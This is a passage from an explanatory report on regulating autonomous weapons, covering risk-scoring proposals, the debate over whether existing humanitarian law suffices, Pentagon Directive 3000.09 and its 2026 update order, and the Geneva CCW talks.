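Setting a maximum error rate for the recogniser in a treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because the same 1% rate of false acceptances can lead to 1% or 68% of attacks hitting the wrong thing, depending on what else is in the area. A treaty could instead require the army to specify the targets, area and time, and to show an acceptable rate of false attacks in comparable conditions. People would still disagree about which conditions are comparable, but they would have evidence to argue about.

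### Scoring the risk instead

Blanchard and colleagues propose assessing a weapon's overall risk rather than asking whether it is predictable. A highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it can do almost no harm. In their method, adapted from climate-change research, assessors consider four things: the hazard (such as the warhead and the weapon's ability to learn), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures exist to reduce the harm. They use these to estimate the severity and likelihood of an event, then look up the result in a table. The paper includes a hypothetical version of this table.

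| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The table's first column is far too broad for weapons, because a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm and a 19% chance both count as negligible. Blanchard and colleagues present the table as a starting point and discuss replacing its categories with continuous scales. An army would at least need separate columns for chances such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

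Their most useful addition is a rating of how strong the evidence is. An event that seems unlikely on weak evidence may deserve the same treatment as a more likely event that people understand well. In testing, 30 flights without a failure are much weaker evidence than 3,000.

The final step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. For this they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

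W = (I × a) ÷ (C × b)

Here I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important the military purpose is in the particular case. The general importance of the principle is a, and that of the military interest is b. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If a and b are equal, I is 4 and C is 2, the result is 2. If a government fighting for survival raises C to 16, the result falls to 0.25, even though the weapon is no safer. The paper itself assigns no numbers, because people might see them as arbitrary.

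This last step doesn't fit the law well. Proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but no military advantage permits an attack on civilians or an indiscriminate attack. Risk scores could help reviewers decide which weapons need more testing or tighter limits, but they can't make it lawful to launch a weapon when nobody knows what it will hit.

### Is existing law enough?

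Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. They have a reasonable case. The law applies to every weapon, whatever technology it uses, and already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit as it requires. The ICRC agrees that the most unpredictable autonomous weapons are probably illegal now. A treaty banning weapons that people can't "sufficiently" predict would leave states to make much the same judgement as they do now. Strict rules could also keep armies from using weapons that would spare civilians, a risk of regulation that Blanchard and colleagues identify.

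States that agree on the existing rules still disagree about basic matters such as when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. General rules also applied to landmines, but many countries still found it necessary to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty. That treaty has not fully succeeded, since several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia.

The American and Russian argument is stronger against the ban on unpredictable weapons than against the ICRC's other proposals. A rule against targeting people, or anything that is not military by nature, would go beyond what most governments think the law now requires. It would also be easier to apply than the ban, because a reviewer can usually find out what a weapon is designed to attack, even when nobody can say how often it will attack something else.

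### Judging machines against soldiers

Soldiers also attack the wrong people and objects, so some argue that a machine only needs to do better than they do. Sullivan worries about opaque AI but thinks such systems may generally distinguish military targets from civilians more accurately than people do. Suppose piloted drones hit the wrong object in 3% of attacks and autonomous ones in 1%. Over 1,000 attacks, an army that refused to use the autonomous drones because they are opaque would make 20 more wrong attacks. Anyone who would ban them has to explain why avoiding opaque systems justifies those additional errors.

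One answer is that the law applies to each attack, not to a weapon's average performance. If the autonomous drones' ten errors all occur near farms at harvest time, using them there could be unlawful even though they do better overall. But this holds only if the commander knows or should know about the pattern. If careful testing gave no sign of it, the commander may have acted lawfully.

A better answer is that a soldier can apply the law again just before firing, as the American crew over Kosovo did when it steered its weapon away from a church. A commander who sends out such a crew doesn't have to foresee everything it may encounter, because the crew will judge for itself later. With an autonomous weapon, the last legal judgement comes at launch, so that judgement has to cover more of what the weapon may encounter. This argument is weaker when the alternative is an artillery shell or a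 long-range missile, which nobody can redirect either.

Boothby also replies that people can identify, understand and learn from a human's mistakes, but may not be able to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI system. This is only partly convincing. Engineers can run a network on the same recorded pictures thousands of times and then correct every copy, as Waymo did when it recalled all its cars, whereas nobody can replay a frightened crew's state of mind. But engineers need the recordings, so Boothby's point applies mainly to weapons that leave none, such as a drone that attacks out of radio contact.

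The comparison also requires figures that nobody has published. An army would need to know how often people and machines attack the wrong object in the same conditions, with the same information and time to decide. If the weapon made fewer of these errors than human soldiers, that would be good evidence in a weapon review, but a commander could not conclude from it that a particular street is a safe place to use the weapon.

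### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision left the core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

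Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these senior reviews, and neither do some supervised weapons, such as those that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review.

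When an approved weapon changes, the directive requires more than repeating old tests. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so officials have to decide whether, for example, three weeks of retraining qualifies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to express concern about a rapid update and ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing or limited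 human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy.

The memorandum requires military AI to be both reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Meeting this requirement takes more than a good score in ordinary tests, and the memorandum itself doesn't call for less testing.

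A later memo, on weapons that defend against drones, is a clearer example of the Pentagon's effort to speed up reviews. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing good evidence saves time without reducing safety. But if a system has a machine-learned component, officials may need new tests to find out whether a change has created a new risk.

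### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on the possible contents of a new international instrument.

The group's treatment of predictability changed considerably between drafts. The December 2025 *Rolling text* would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also recommended preventing weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters through real-time learning, but it did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability". The July 2026 draft kept the prohibition and added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability,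 according to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

The final report, which the group adopted in early September, no longer mentions any of those four qualities. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report also omits the earlier references to design and development. It still restricts weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law, and the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists do not include the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate.

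These changes probably matter more to developers than to commanders. Existing law requires commanders to foresee an attack's effects, regardless of the report's wording. The deleted words would have set expectations for the weapon itself while engineers could still change the training data or add a sensor.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

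Most of the convention's members want such negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) puts the membership at 128. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In March, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the talks failed. Those countries could then adopt stricter rules on predictability, but the rules would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined.
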